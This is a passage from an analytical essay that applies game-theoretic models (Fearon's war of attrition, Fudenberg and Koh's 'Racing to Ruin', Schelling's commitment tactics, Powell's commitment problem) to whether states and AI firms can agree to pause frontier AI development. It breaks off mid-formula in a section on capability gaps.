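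Enforcement of a deal depends on the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag, so halving either one makes cheating less attractive by the same amount. In bargaining, halving the discount rate doubles the expected wait, but halving the detection lag leaves it unchanged, provided that both deals were already enforceable. If neither was, better detection can start a war of attrition by giving the states something worth bargaining over.

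When states expect any deal to collapse, they have no reason to bargain hard. Fearon predicts that they will instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The incident channel and regular dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 fit this prediction better than they fit hard bargaining over the terms of a binding limit.

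Fearon also considers the case where each state's yearly cost of going without a deal lies between 1 and 2, and only that state knows the figure. States with lower costs hold out longer, which removes the strange result for unequal players. At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a cost of 1.5 waits about four years before conceding, and one with a cost of 1.1 waits 17. The first concession comes after about three years on average. (Fearon's printed figure for the expected delay, roughly 1/*r* or ten years, is how long the more stubborn state would have been willing to wait.) A state shows that its cost is low by holding out, so talks alone may not settle the matter sooner. The exact length of the delay should not be taken too seriously, because Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) show that when both sides have private information there is generally a continuum of equilibria, which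 can differ in how aggressively each side plays or in how likely it is to concede immediately.

The early Cold War is Fearon's main example. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could get from Moscow, which is a deadlock. Fearon thinks President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were holding out for better terms. Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output" and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power cheaply. He regarded the race as costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire first. An American official who opposes a limit on AI today because China is short of chips could be reasoning the same way. Deadlock and holding out are hard to tell apart from outside,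 but a government that is holding out might settle if it came to doubt that waiting would bring better terms.

A firm deadline can end the waiting. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. The deadline worked because Congress had set it and the administration had not asked for an extension. Negotiators in the later Uruguay Round let similar deadlines pass three times. The length of the proposed deal also matters. In Fearon's model, states agree faster when the gains from cooperation expire sooner, because they have less to win by holding out. A one-year limit on AI training should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one.

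In Fearon's model, states can choose between only two deals, though he acknowledges that real negotiators can usually split the difference. When both sides know each other's costs, models that allow any compromise typically predict immediate agreement. When they don't, some equilibria still involve long delays, because a state with low costs has to hold out to prove that its costs are low and get good terms. Compromise is easier on a compute cap, which can be set at any level, than on who stops first, which is harder to divide.

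### When each firm sees the other stop

In Fearon's model, delay causes losses but never disaster. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, adds the possibility of disaster. As the first section described, each of two firms decides when to stop development permanently. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

A firm deciding whether to take one more step compares the rate at which further progress would increase its profits with the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while development continues. When the hazard is higher, the firm would like to stop if its rival did the same.

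Fudenberg and Koh find that when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the technology never passes a certain ceiling in any equilibrium. The ceiling is the level at which a firm would stop if it expected its rival's technology to stay at that same level. This is the most favourable assumption a firm could make about competition, since a real rival would keep advancing and erode its profits. If stopping is the better choice even under this assumption, it is also better for any firm that can make its rival stop.

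At the ceiling, a firm loses nothing by stopping first. A firm left racing alone would want to stop, so if one firm stops, the other sees it and stops too, before it gets ahead. Each firm knows this in advance, so neither has a reason to go further. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops can count on the others to follow.

There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started development. Rivalry can push the technology from the floor up to the ceiling. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing prize while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The floor is then about 1.9 units of development time and the ceiling about 3.5. The chance of a disaster along the way is 44% if the firms stop at the floor and 78% if they stop at the ceiling. Instant observation ends the race,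 but not necessarily at a level anyone else would consider safe, because the firms care only about their own profits.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then introduce a detection lag. After a firm stops, its rival does not find out until a random time later. The average lag is 1/ω, where ω (omega) is the detection rate, so a rate of 2 per year means an average lag of six months.

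During the lag, the firm that stopped first loses profits to its rival and still faces the danger of a disaster.

To calculate it, Fudenberg and Koh use an example with a constant hazard λ. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's improves, and the firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. They set *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Since λ is greater than α, the technology has already reached the ceiling, and firms that could see each other would stop at once. Per unit of current profit, three courses of play are worth the following:

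| Course of play | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never does | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |

Stopping first against a rival who responds only when the news arrives is worth somewhere between 0.74 and 10, depending on the lag. It is better than racing until disaster if the detection rate is above

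*r*α / (λ − α + β)

which is 1/15 in the example. Below that rate, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. Each would prefer a joint stop, but stopping alone would leave it exposed for too long. There are other equilibria in which both stop, so slow detection makes the catastrophe possible rather than inevitable. Above 1/15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

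A detection rate of 1/15 means an average lag of 15 units of time, whereas disaster arrives after one unit on average, so a firm's stop has only a one-in-sixteen chance of being detected before a disaster. Stopping is still worth the risk because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race. A firm that discounted the future at 0.5 instead of 0.1 would need a detection rate of 1/3.

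Even above the threshold, each firm would rather stop second, because the second firm improves its technology while the first stands still. This preference makes the race a war of attrition. Faster detection reduces the gain from waiting. At a detection rate of 100, stopping second is worth only about 0.07 more than stopping first, while racing together for another unit of time lowers a firm's payoff by about 7.5. In the classic formula, *V* shrinks with the lag and *c* does not, so concessions come quickly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most proportional to the average lag once detection is fast enough. With the example's numbers and a detection rate of 100, their bound is about 0.18 units of time.

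In Fearon's model, patient states wait longer because they pay a fixed amount each year to compete for a prize that lasts indefinitely. In *Racing to Ruin*, a patient firm also has more to gain by outlasting its rival, but it has more to lose by delaying because waiting puts the whole future at risk. When detection is fast, these two effects cancel out. Patience also lowers the detection rate a firm needs before it will stop first. Fearon's warning about long horizons therefore applies best when the cost of waiting is something like military spending, and less well when each month could bring a disaster that ends the contest.

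### A rival who may never stop

So far each firm has been certain that its rival would stop once it learned that the firm had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A government that thinks the danger is negligible, and so has the payoffs of a deadlock, would behave the same way without being irrational in the ordinary sense.

Two kinds of cooperation are possible, and they require different amounts of trust. In the first, one firm stops and hopes the other will follow when it finds out. This is worth 3.24 at a detection rate of 0.5 if the rival is rational, but only 0.74 if the rival is crazy. Racing until disaster is worth 1.18. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival is rational is above about 17% (odds of 0.211).

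In the second kind, both firms plan to stop on the same date. Neither has to go first, but each is tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45 against a rational rival, compared with 10 for stopping on time, but it avoids the loss from stopping alone if the rival is crazy. A firm will keep to the date if the chance that its rival is rational is above about 9% (odds of 0.096).

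These two boundaries create three zones at a detection rate of 0.5:

- Low trust, below 9%: in every equilibrium, both firms race until disaster.
- Medium trust, between 9% and 17%: rational firms may stop together immediately, or they may race until disaster. Both are equilibria.
- High trust, above 17%: two rational firms cannot be certain to race forever. The chance that they do is at most the square of the boundary odds divided by the actual odds. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, this limit is about 4%.

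Changing the detection rate moves the two boundaries in opposite directions. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these values for the example:

| Detection rate | Average lag | Firms can stop together if trust is above | A firm will stop first if trust is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

If each side can learn sooner that the other has stopped, going first is safer, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But each side also loses less by waiting for confirmation, so the two need more trust to keep to a plan to stop on the same date.

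Suppose two firms each think there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational (odds of 0.09). At a detection rate of 0.25, they can agree to stop together, because waiting to confirm that the other has stopped would take too long to be safe. At 0.5, confirmation comes soon enough that each would rather wait for it, so they can no longer agree to stop together. Going first is still too risky, so they race until disaster. At a rate of 2, a stop is detected quickly enough that a firm is willing to go first. Fudenberg and Koh put the two turning points at detection rates of about 0.43 and 1.79. Between these rates, firms are worse off than they would be with slower detection, at a rate below 0.43.

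This reversal happens only when trust is very low. In the example, a firm has to believe that the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection never makes it inevitable that the firms race until disaster. Below 4.7%, no detection rate is high enough to get either firm to stop.

The percentages depend on the assumed payoffs. If firms discounted the future at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the boundaries at a detection rate of 0.5 would rise from 9% and 17% to about 26% and 72%. (The higher discount rate also satisfies the paper's stated condition, *r* > α − β. The paper's own example does not, although its values are still finite.) The direction of the effects is more reliable than any particular level of trust. A government planning inspections should ask whether they would give its rival a reason to reciprocate or only make waiting more comfortable.

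### How this differs from chicken

In the earlier game of chicken, both players race about 35% of the time, and that outcome is final. In a war of attrition, a mutual race lasts until one side stops, and the chance of disaster grows the longer it continues. Two sides that intended to race can still avoid the worst outcome if one changes its mind in time.

The model in *Racing to Ruin* also differs from chicken in what happens after a concession. In chicken, a player whose rival has yielded wants to keep racing, so the player who yields is left behind. In the model, a firm that learns its rival has stopped wants to stop too, because the danger now outweighs anything it could gain by continuing. A concession therefore leads to a mutual pause, and the firm that stopped first loses only the ground its rival covers during the detection lag.

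If neither firm could ever learn what the other had done, the example would be an assurance game. Both stopping is worth 10, racing while the rival has stopped is worth 1.67, a mutual race 1.18 and stopping alone 0.74. Detection makes the contest resemble chicken. At a detection rate of 0.5, stopping first is worth 3.24, so a firm would rather stop first than have neither stop, but it would still prefer the other to stop first.

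The remedies therefore differ. A mutual pause in chicken has to be protected against players who want to break it, whereas two rational firms in this war of attrition would want to keep a pause once they reached it, and the difficulty is reaching it before a disaster. This difference depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI.

### Equal firms, permanent stops and danger that ends

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* start level, advance at the same speed and have the same payoffs, unlike real competitors. A firm that is behind would lock in its disadvantage by stopping for good, while the leader might be able to stop and still be ahead when its rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows for a gap. In that model, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, if it ever does, and only the leader decides whether to wait.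 The first concession therefore falls to the leader, which largely settles who should go first, although the leader may still refuse.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that both firms know how dangerous the technology is. If one firm thought the hazard was 1 and the other thought it was 0.1, they would disagree about whether they had reached the ceiling. The second firm would keep racing after the first had stopped, and the first could not tell the second apart from a crazy type.

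The model treats stopping as irreversible. Fudenberg and Koh justify this by the cost of rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organizational capacity, which could make a long halt hard to undo. A moratorium of a few months would be much easier to reverse. If a firm can resume development on discovering that its rival has not stopped, it risks less by stopping first, and a rival who never stops is less of a threat. But the firm's promise to stay stopped is also less credible.

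*Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops this assumption, so the problem becomes keeping both firms at a safe pace rather than who stops first. A shorter lag makes pacing easier to sustain in that paper, as the previous section explained. Transparency does harm in *Racing to Ruin* when a firm has to verify a permanent stop by a rival it barely trusts, so the result is not a general argument against inspection.

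The assumption that danger ends with development matters most. It may be reasonable if the main fear is that a training run will produce a system that escapes control, but less so if people can steal or misuse existing models. In the numerical example, a joint stop is worth 10 only because it removes the hazard completely. If the hazard stayed at its current level, a joint stop would be worth 0.91, less than the 1.18 from racing until disaster. Neither firm would then want to stop, however quickly it could observe the other, so the war of attrition would become a deadlock.

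Fudenberg and Koh study persistent danger in an appendix, assuming that firms observe each other instantly. Stopping cannot undo the danger that already exists, so a firm compares the growth in its profits only with the additional danger that further progress would create. This generally raises the ceiling. A firm that believes the worst risks are already present has less reason to stop than one that expects them to come from the next model.

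*Cooperating against Catastrophe* takes a middle position, in which existing models remain dangerous during a pause but the danger shrinks as safety research catches up. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, firms that have raced for a year from a safe starting point need to pause for another year before the danger is gone. The value of a pause therefore depends on how much safety research advances during it, and a pause that also stopped safety research would not reduce the danger.

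The same appendix to *Racing to Ruin* lets the hazard depend on how many firms are still developing. A firm then loses less by stopping alone, because its stop reduces the hazard even if its rival never responds. In the numerical example, if a single racer created half as much hazard as two, stopping beside a rival who never stops would be worth 1.18, the same as a mutual race, so a firm would lose nothing by going first. If a single racer created less than half the hazard, a firm would rather stop alone than continue a mutual race, as in the game of chicken, and would not need to trust its rival.

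## Commitments to hold out and promises that cannot be believed

A party facing a long wait can try to end it by making itself unable to yield. If its rival sees this and believes it, the rival can only concede or let the race go on without an agreement. An agreement can also fail because a party that wants to promise restraint has no way to bind itself to the promise.

### The driver who cannot swerve

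In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided that the other driver sees this and can still steer. In the chicken case of the worked example, if one player has locked itself into racing, the other gets −9.75 by pausing alone or −12.875 by racing too. It therefore pauses, and the player that committed to racing gets 4.5. When neither player can predict the other, each has an expected payoff of −5.75.

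*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) explains the logic with the sale of a house. A buyer values the house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying even $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller cannot see the bet, or if he can find the third party and pay them a small sum to cancel it.

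Governments can bind themselves in similar ways. Schelling noted that American negotiators hold a firmer position when Congress has fixed it by law and will not meet again in time to change it. Negotiators can also make public statements that stir up opinion at home until they cannot make any concession. A statute forbidding the president to accept any limit on AI training would combine both methods. Democracies and dictatorships differ in how easily they can make such commitments, and even the parties may not know how strong a commitment is.

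A state cannot commit itself to fight just by saying it will. In a model in Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, one state can announce what it would fight for before its rival decides how much to demand. If a state loses nothing by making the announcement, one that would give in says the same thing as one that would fight, so the rival ignores it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Berlin already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

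An announcement is more credible if whoever makes it would be penalized for breaking it. Political scientists call the penalties that leaders face at home for backing down "audience costs". In the chicken example, yielding to a racing rival is better than a mutual race by 3.125. A leader who would lose more than that by breaking a public vow to race will keep the vow, and a rival who knows this will yield, but a smaller penalty would not change what either does.

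The same vow does harm if the game is an assurance game. If the risk is 15% whether one side races or both do, a mutual pause is worth 0 and racing against a paused rival is worth −6.5. A leader who would lose more than 6.5 by breaking the vow and pausing will race whatever the rival does. The rival then races too, and both get −12.875. A government that mistakes this game for chicken may therefore make the vow and destroy the agreement it would have liked most.

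This possibility matters for American policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that talk of a race could push it into one. President Trump has insisted that the United States leads China and "will continue to do so". Yet his administration has loosened export controls several times, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The vow to stay ahead has evidently not constrained him much. It may still alarm Beijing, in which case the United States suffers the drawbacks of a commitment without gaining its bargaining power.

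### When both sides bind themselves

If one side can bind itself irrevocably, so can the other. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each able to make a final offer that binds from the moment of signing. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, no sale is possible at any price. Someone known to be unreachable by message has an advantage, because the other person cannot deter them by committing first.

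Suppose each side in the worked example decides whether to lock itself into racing without knowing the other's decision. If neither does, they play the ordinary game of chicken, worth −5.75 to each. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other, each locks itself in about 77% of the time, so both do 59% of the time, which makes a mutual race certain. The average payoff falls to −8.8, so both would be better off if commitment were impossible.

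The problem remains when commitments are unreliable. If each attempt to bind oneself has an even chance of working, each side does better by trying, whatever the other does, because a failed attempt carries no penalty in this example. Both sides therefore try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and are stuck. The incentive to try holds as long as attempts succeed less than about 77% of the time. This gives both sides reason to make vows whose strength nobody can judge, as is the case with most political vows.

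Schelling saw secrecy as a partial remedy. A negotiator can stake a reputation on a position only if the public knows both the opening offer and the result, so two governments that fear a deadlock may agree to keep their talks confidential. But campaigners and legislators want to know what limits on AI their governments are offering. Publishing the final agreement but not the opening positions would reduce the risk of deadlock.

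Timing also matters. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling borrowed from accident law the idea of the "last clear chance", the period in which only one party can still prevent a collision. When both sides dread the collision, the advantage often lies with the side that has arranged matters to its liking and left that last chance to the other. A government would be in this position if it had already built its data centres and signed away its power to close them, but not if it had only announced plans to do so, because its rival could still expect it to reconsider.

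### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

A state can also commit itself to stopping its rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. This would appeal to a state considering a first concession, because it could pause and still have a way to stop a rival that did not.

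The threat must hurt the rival enough to deter it without hurting the threatening state so much that nobody believes it. Suppose a state has paused and its rival is racing, too far ahead to catch. The risk of disaster is 5%, so doing nothing is worth −9.75 to the paused state, and racing unopposed is worth 4.5 to the rival. Sabotage stops the project with probability *s* and returns both to 0, but the confrontation lowers each side's payoff by *k* whether or not the sabotage works. The paused state will carry out the threat if *k* is less than 9.75*s*. The rival will hold back if *k* is more than 4.5(1 − *s*).

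If sabotage has an even chance of success, *k* has to lie between 2.25 and 4.9. If *k* reflects the risk of a nuclear war, and such a war would be as bad as an AI disaster (−100), that risk has to be between about 2% and 5%. With a smaller risk the rival will race anyway, and with a larger one the paused state would rather lose the race than attempt sabotage. If sabotage works less than 32% of the time, no level of risk satisfies both conditions.

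Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether sabotage by cyberattack could stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. In the example, the first doubt is about *s* and the second about *k*. But they think a state might run the kind of risk that the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed.

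A target can also make sabotage less likely to succeed. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists hardening AGI facilities and hiding them among the possible defences. Hiding facilities from attack also makes it harder for inspectors to find out whether a state has paused. Mueller also notes that some attacks, such as cyberattacks and assassinations, may be impossible to attribute. This lowers *k* for the saboteur, which makes the threat easier to carry out. But at an even chance of success and no other cost, the rival still expects to gain 2.25 by racing, so it keeps trying and the sabotage has to continue.

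When a threat would be too damaging to carry out, Schelling's answer is to remove the choice. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling doubted that a government obliged to appear responsible could rely on such performances. An automatic response to an AI project would have a further weakness, because someone must first decide that the project is prohibited. Soviet officers could recognise a column of tanks, but a large training run for medical research may look much like one for a weapon. An automatic attack on a country that had kept its word would leave that country no reason to keep it again.

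### The promise a stronger party will want to break

A limit on AI requires at least two promises. One is to stay within the limit, for example by not training a model above a certain size. The other is not to use any later advantage, whether from an existing lead or from progress the agreement allows, to force worse terms on the other parties. Inspectors can check the first promise but can do much less about the second, which a party can break openly after years of perfect compliance.

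Suppose two countries obey a cap on training runs while one of them keeps building data centres, which the cap does not cover. The other country can inspect every training run and find no violation. But the builder is gaining the ability to race ahead when the agreement ends, and can use that prospect to demand better terms. The other country may therefore prefer to refuse the cap now, while it can still keep up.

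Fearon identified this mechanism in his account of preventive war. In his model, the two states know everything about each other and neither wants conquest for its own sake. The state that is growing stronger would gladly promise to keep its future demands modest, because that would remove the other's reason to attack, but once strong it will do better by demanding more. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion.

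Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let two states divide something that yields a steady benefit each year, such as territory. War gives all of it to the winner but destroys a fraction *d* of its value. The rising state's chance of winning will increase by Δ. If both states are patient, the declining one prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

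Say that war destroys 10% of the value, and that the rising state would win 30% of the time today and 50% of the time next year. The shares are then as follows:

| | Rising state | Declining state | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 27% | 63% | 10% |
| Best peace the declining state can get next year | 45% | 55% | 0% |

The declining state can expect 63% from a war today. From next year, its rival could get 45% by fighting and will therefore accept no less, which leaves the declining state at most 55%. Any permanent division that gave the declining state between 63% and 73% would be better than war for both, but the rising state cannot bind itself to such a division. With these figures, a shift of more than 11 percentage points is enough to cause a war between patient states.

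The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose both states value each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's, and war today is worth 6.3 years of the full benefit to the declining state. If the rising state hands over everything for one year and then takes its 45%, peace is worth only 5.95. If the same shift takes place in two equal yearly steps, the rising state can hand over everything for two years, which makes peace worth 6.36 and leaves the declining state no reason to fight.

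The pace of AI progress is part of the commitment problem. If new capabilities turn into economic and military power over a decade, the parties have many chances to compensate each other. If this happens within months, no payment made today may be large enough, and a promise about what happens afterward is worthless. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's framework to the race for superintelligence and finds that commitment problems, more than private information, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state achieves it.

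Plans for one country to win first and be generous later depend heavily on the promise of generosity. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a healthy lead, use part of it for safety, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. China could not enforce that offer, because it would take effect only after China had lost the power to refuse. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack before the lead became decisive, and that the United States would still want a safety regime once it had won. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

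How much power would shift is disputed. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that North Korea is secure against invasion despite its tiny economy, because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail over a stronger one. If he is right, even a very large lead in AI would give a country only a modest advantage in bargaining over another nuclear power's vital interests, and Δ might stay below the threshold. His argument offers less reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons and none to companies.

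### Concessions that weaken the next bargaining position

Some concessions shift power by themselves. Powell cites Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the territory had an advantage in the next dispute. Chips and data centres are similar, because a government that gives them up has less to bargain with when its rival asks for more. It is therefore reasonable to fear that one concession will lead to another.

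Even so, the government should not necessarily refuse. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which a state makes a series of demands for territory and grows stronger with each gain. As long as small gains bring only small increases in strength, the two states never fight. Each demand leaves the conceding state exactly as well off as fighting would, so it gives way step by step. It may end up with very little, but it never does worse than it would by resisting.

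Bargaining breaks down when one concession causes a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell calculates that the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is again 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the value. A state asked to dismantle its largest computing clusters all at once could therefore have good reason to refuse, even if it would accept the same reduction in stages. Stages help only if none of them causes such a jump. If a country needs some minimum amount of computing power to build superintelligence, the stage that takes it below that minimum will fail.

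Fearon mentions another remedy, in which a rising state hands over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. This may be in the rising state's own interest, because a weaker state is a less tempting target for a preventive attack. The AI equivalent would be sharing chips or model access with the country that is falling behind. The United States still restricts chip exports to China, although its decision to allow some H200 shipments was a step in this direction. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AGI could one day help countries make binding commitments, but this would come too late for an agreement about whether to build it.

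### What repetition can enforce

Without a court to enforce a promise, states can rely on the future. Take the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example, with a 5% risk however many players race. Racing against a paused rival is worth 4.5, a mutual pause 0 and a mutual race −2.625. Suppose the players face this choice again and again and follow a grim trigger, so that one cheat brings a permanent race. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received in the next round. A player that cheats gains 4.5 once and loses 2.625 in every later round, so cheating does not pay if

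4.5 < 2.625 × δ/(1 − δ)

The condition holds when δ exceeds 0.63, so players who value the next round at more than 63% of the present one can keep a pause going without outside enforcement. A round lasts as long as it takes to detect cheating and respond. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, the pause would survive even if that took about four years.

This result assumes that both players are still there for the next round. Fearon's counterexample is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. If one kills the other, nobody is left to punish the killer. Fearon concludes that repetition cannot produce cooperation here, however much the two care about the future.

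If a successful cheat in the AI race also ends the contest, the cheater gets 4.5 and faces no punishment. Keeping the pause is worth 0, so cheating is better at any discount factor, however patient the party is.

There are many possibilities between these extremes. Let *w* be the chance that a cheat is final, meaning that the cheater can no longer be punished, and assume for now that it gains nothing further after the first round. The discount factor needed to sustain a pause rises with *w*:

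| Chance that a cheat is final (*w*) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.94 |
| 100% | None is high enough |

A pause can thus survive a considerable chance that cheating succeeds, if the parties are patient. But a final victory would probably keep benefiting the winner in later rounds. If it were worth another 4.5 in each of them, cheating would be the better choice at any discount factor once *w* exceeded 37%. Beyond that point, a patient player has more reason to cheat than an impatient one, because it places more value on those later gains.

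The calculation also assumes the players would survive a disaster. A permanent race would carry a 5% risk of disaster in every round, and after 14 rounds a disaster would be more likely than not. Both players would therefore have a strong reason to forgive cheating and return to the pause. Returning to the pause is good for safety once someone has cheated, but a player who expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

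### If one win is final

Some opponents of a pause base their argument on the gunslingers' problem. They argue that nuclear deterrence lasts because a country can win only by using its bombs, and everyone would know within minutes. But a country could reach superintelligence in secret, and its lead might then reinforce itself until nobody could catch up. Other countries would have no later chance to punish the cheating, so, they say, a rational government must race however dangerous it thinks the technology is.

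The reasoning about repetition is correct, but the conclusion that the danger is irrelevant goes too far, because it assumes that the prize is worth the risk. A final victory tempts a player only if winning, after allowing for the chance of disaster, is worth more than the pause. In the worked example, this stops being true when the risk reaches 9.1%. Above that level, a player whose rival had paused would not want to race even if it were certain never to be caught, so no threat of punishment would be needed to deter it.

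A variant of the argument starts from the fact that nobody knows the probabilities. A government that cannot estimate the chance of a rival cheating might choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what it got and the best it could have got. Pausing seems to carry the greater regret if the gain from winning is enormous, but the worked example shows that this depends heavily on leaving out disaster. Pausing causes a regret of at most 10, when the rival also pauses and racing would have been perfectly safe. Racing against a paused rival causes a regret of 110*p* − 10, where *p* is the risk of disaster, and this exceeds 10 once *p* is above about 18%. Under this rule, a government that cannot rule out a risk that high should therefore pause.

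One win also might not be final. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a country that lost the AI race could still threaten the winner with terrible damage. He expects that even a cyberattack on the loser's nuclear command systems would disable them only temporarily. Other analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would soon erode any lead. These arguments make *w* smaller for the United States and China. They have little effect on *w* for a company, which a rival can drive out of business, though a company can usually appeal to its government.

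The opponents' argument is strongest for a government that puts the risk at a few per cent and expects a sudden, hidden and irreversible breakthrough. For such a government, threats of future punishment are useless, and an agreement would have to stop cheating before it succeeded.

### Could a few leaders simply agree?

Some people who favour a pause think this makes the problem sound harder than it is. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all warned that AI could be catastrophic. They are rich, capable and well connected, and they know how to reach one another. It is fair to ask what would stop them and the leader of China from arranging a mutual pause if they all wanted one.

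Fearon gives this view some support. He thought it farfetched that a few states would fail to reach the best outcome if coordination were their only problem, and he expected communication to resolve a stag hunt easily. At a 15% risk, each of the five leaders would want to pause if sure that the others would, so they would need a meeting, a date and some reassurance.

Even then, a promise to pause is weak evidence that whoever makes it intends to keep it. At that risk, a player that means to race gets −6.5 if its rival pauses and −12.875 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to pause and has good reason to promise to pause too. Once both sides believe the promise, keeping it is in their interest, but the promise alone gives neither side much reason to believe it. A leader who ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same promise. In September 2026 the biggest companies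 endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another, and those endorsements could have come from either kind of leader.

In a prisoner's dilemma, leaders can agree quickly and still have reason to break the agreement. Even a sincere promise doesn't solve the problem when power is about to shift, because the party that will become stronger can intend to be generous now and change its mind later.

The leaders may also have less freedom than their wealth suggests. Company heads depend on boards, investors and staff who expect progress, and a chief executive who stopped could lose the job to someone who would continue. Powell shows how such pressures can prevent a bargain between states. In his model, a faction governs one of two states and must give the opposing faction a minimum share of the country's resources. Winning a war makes the ruling faction more likely to stay in power than settling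 does.

Suppose each state has an even chance of winning a war, and war destroys 10% of the value at stake. In each state, the ruling faction receives 80% of what the state has and the other faction 20%. One state's ruling faction has a 50% chance of keeping power if it settles and a 70% chance if it fights and wins. It will reject any settlement that gives its state less than 55.8% of the value, but the other state will concede at most 55%. They fight, although each country as a whole would be better off with peace. If winning did not improve the faction's hold on power, it would accept anything above 45%.

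A few leaders could therefore agree quickly if they all believed the danger was high and could stay in office after agreeing to a pause. Persuading an AI company's investors, or a president's supporters, that a pause was not a defeat might help an agreement as much as persuading the rival. Public vows to win the race make these investors and supporters harder to persuade.

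## How gaps in capability and compute change who refuses

Most of the models so far assume two equally strong sides. When one side is ahead, it may be able to slow down and still finish first, while the other side gains little from a pause that keeps it behind. Which side refuses a limit depends on the size of the gap, the stakes, and how the limit would change the gap.

### How the choice changes as the lead grows

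In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four quantities decide what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and economic size. It is zero when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. (It is not the payoff W of the earlier worked example.) A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
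- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be relative to the value of a safe win. Both states pay it, whoever built the system.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about what superintelligence requires. The lower it is, the more reliably the stronger state wins.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

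With σ = 0.1, a state's chance of winning is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when it leads by 0.1 and 95% when it leads by 0.3. A state that races skips safety work, which gives it a boost of 0.15 on the same scale as the gap. If it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses is slower, and is safe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt, but in their payoffs one of the two states still builds superintelligence.

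Each state pauses once C is high enough, and how high depends on what its rival does. Let *q* be the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice, *s* the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and *B* the boost from racing divided by the uncertainty, (1 − *s*)/σ. The state pauses if C is at least

- (W/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1 when the rival pauses
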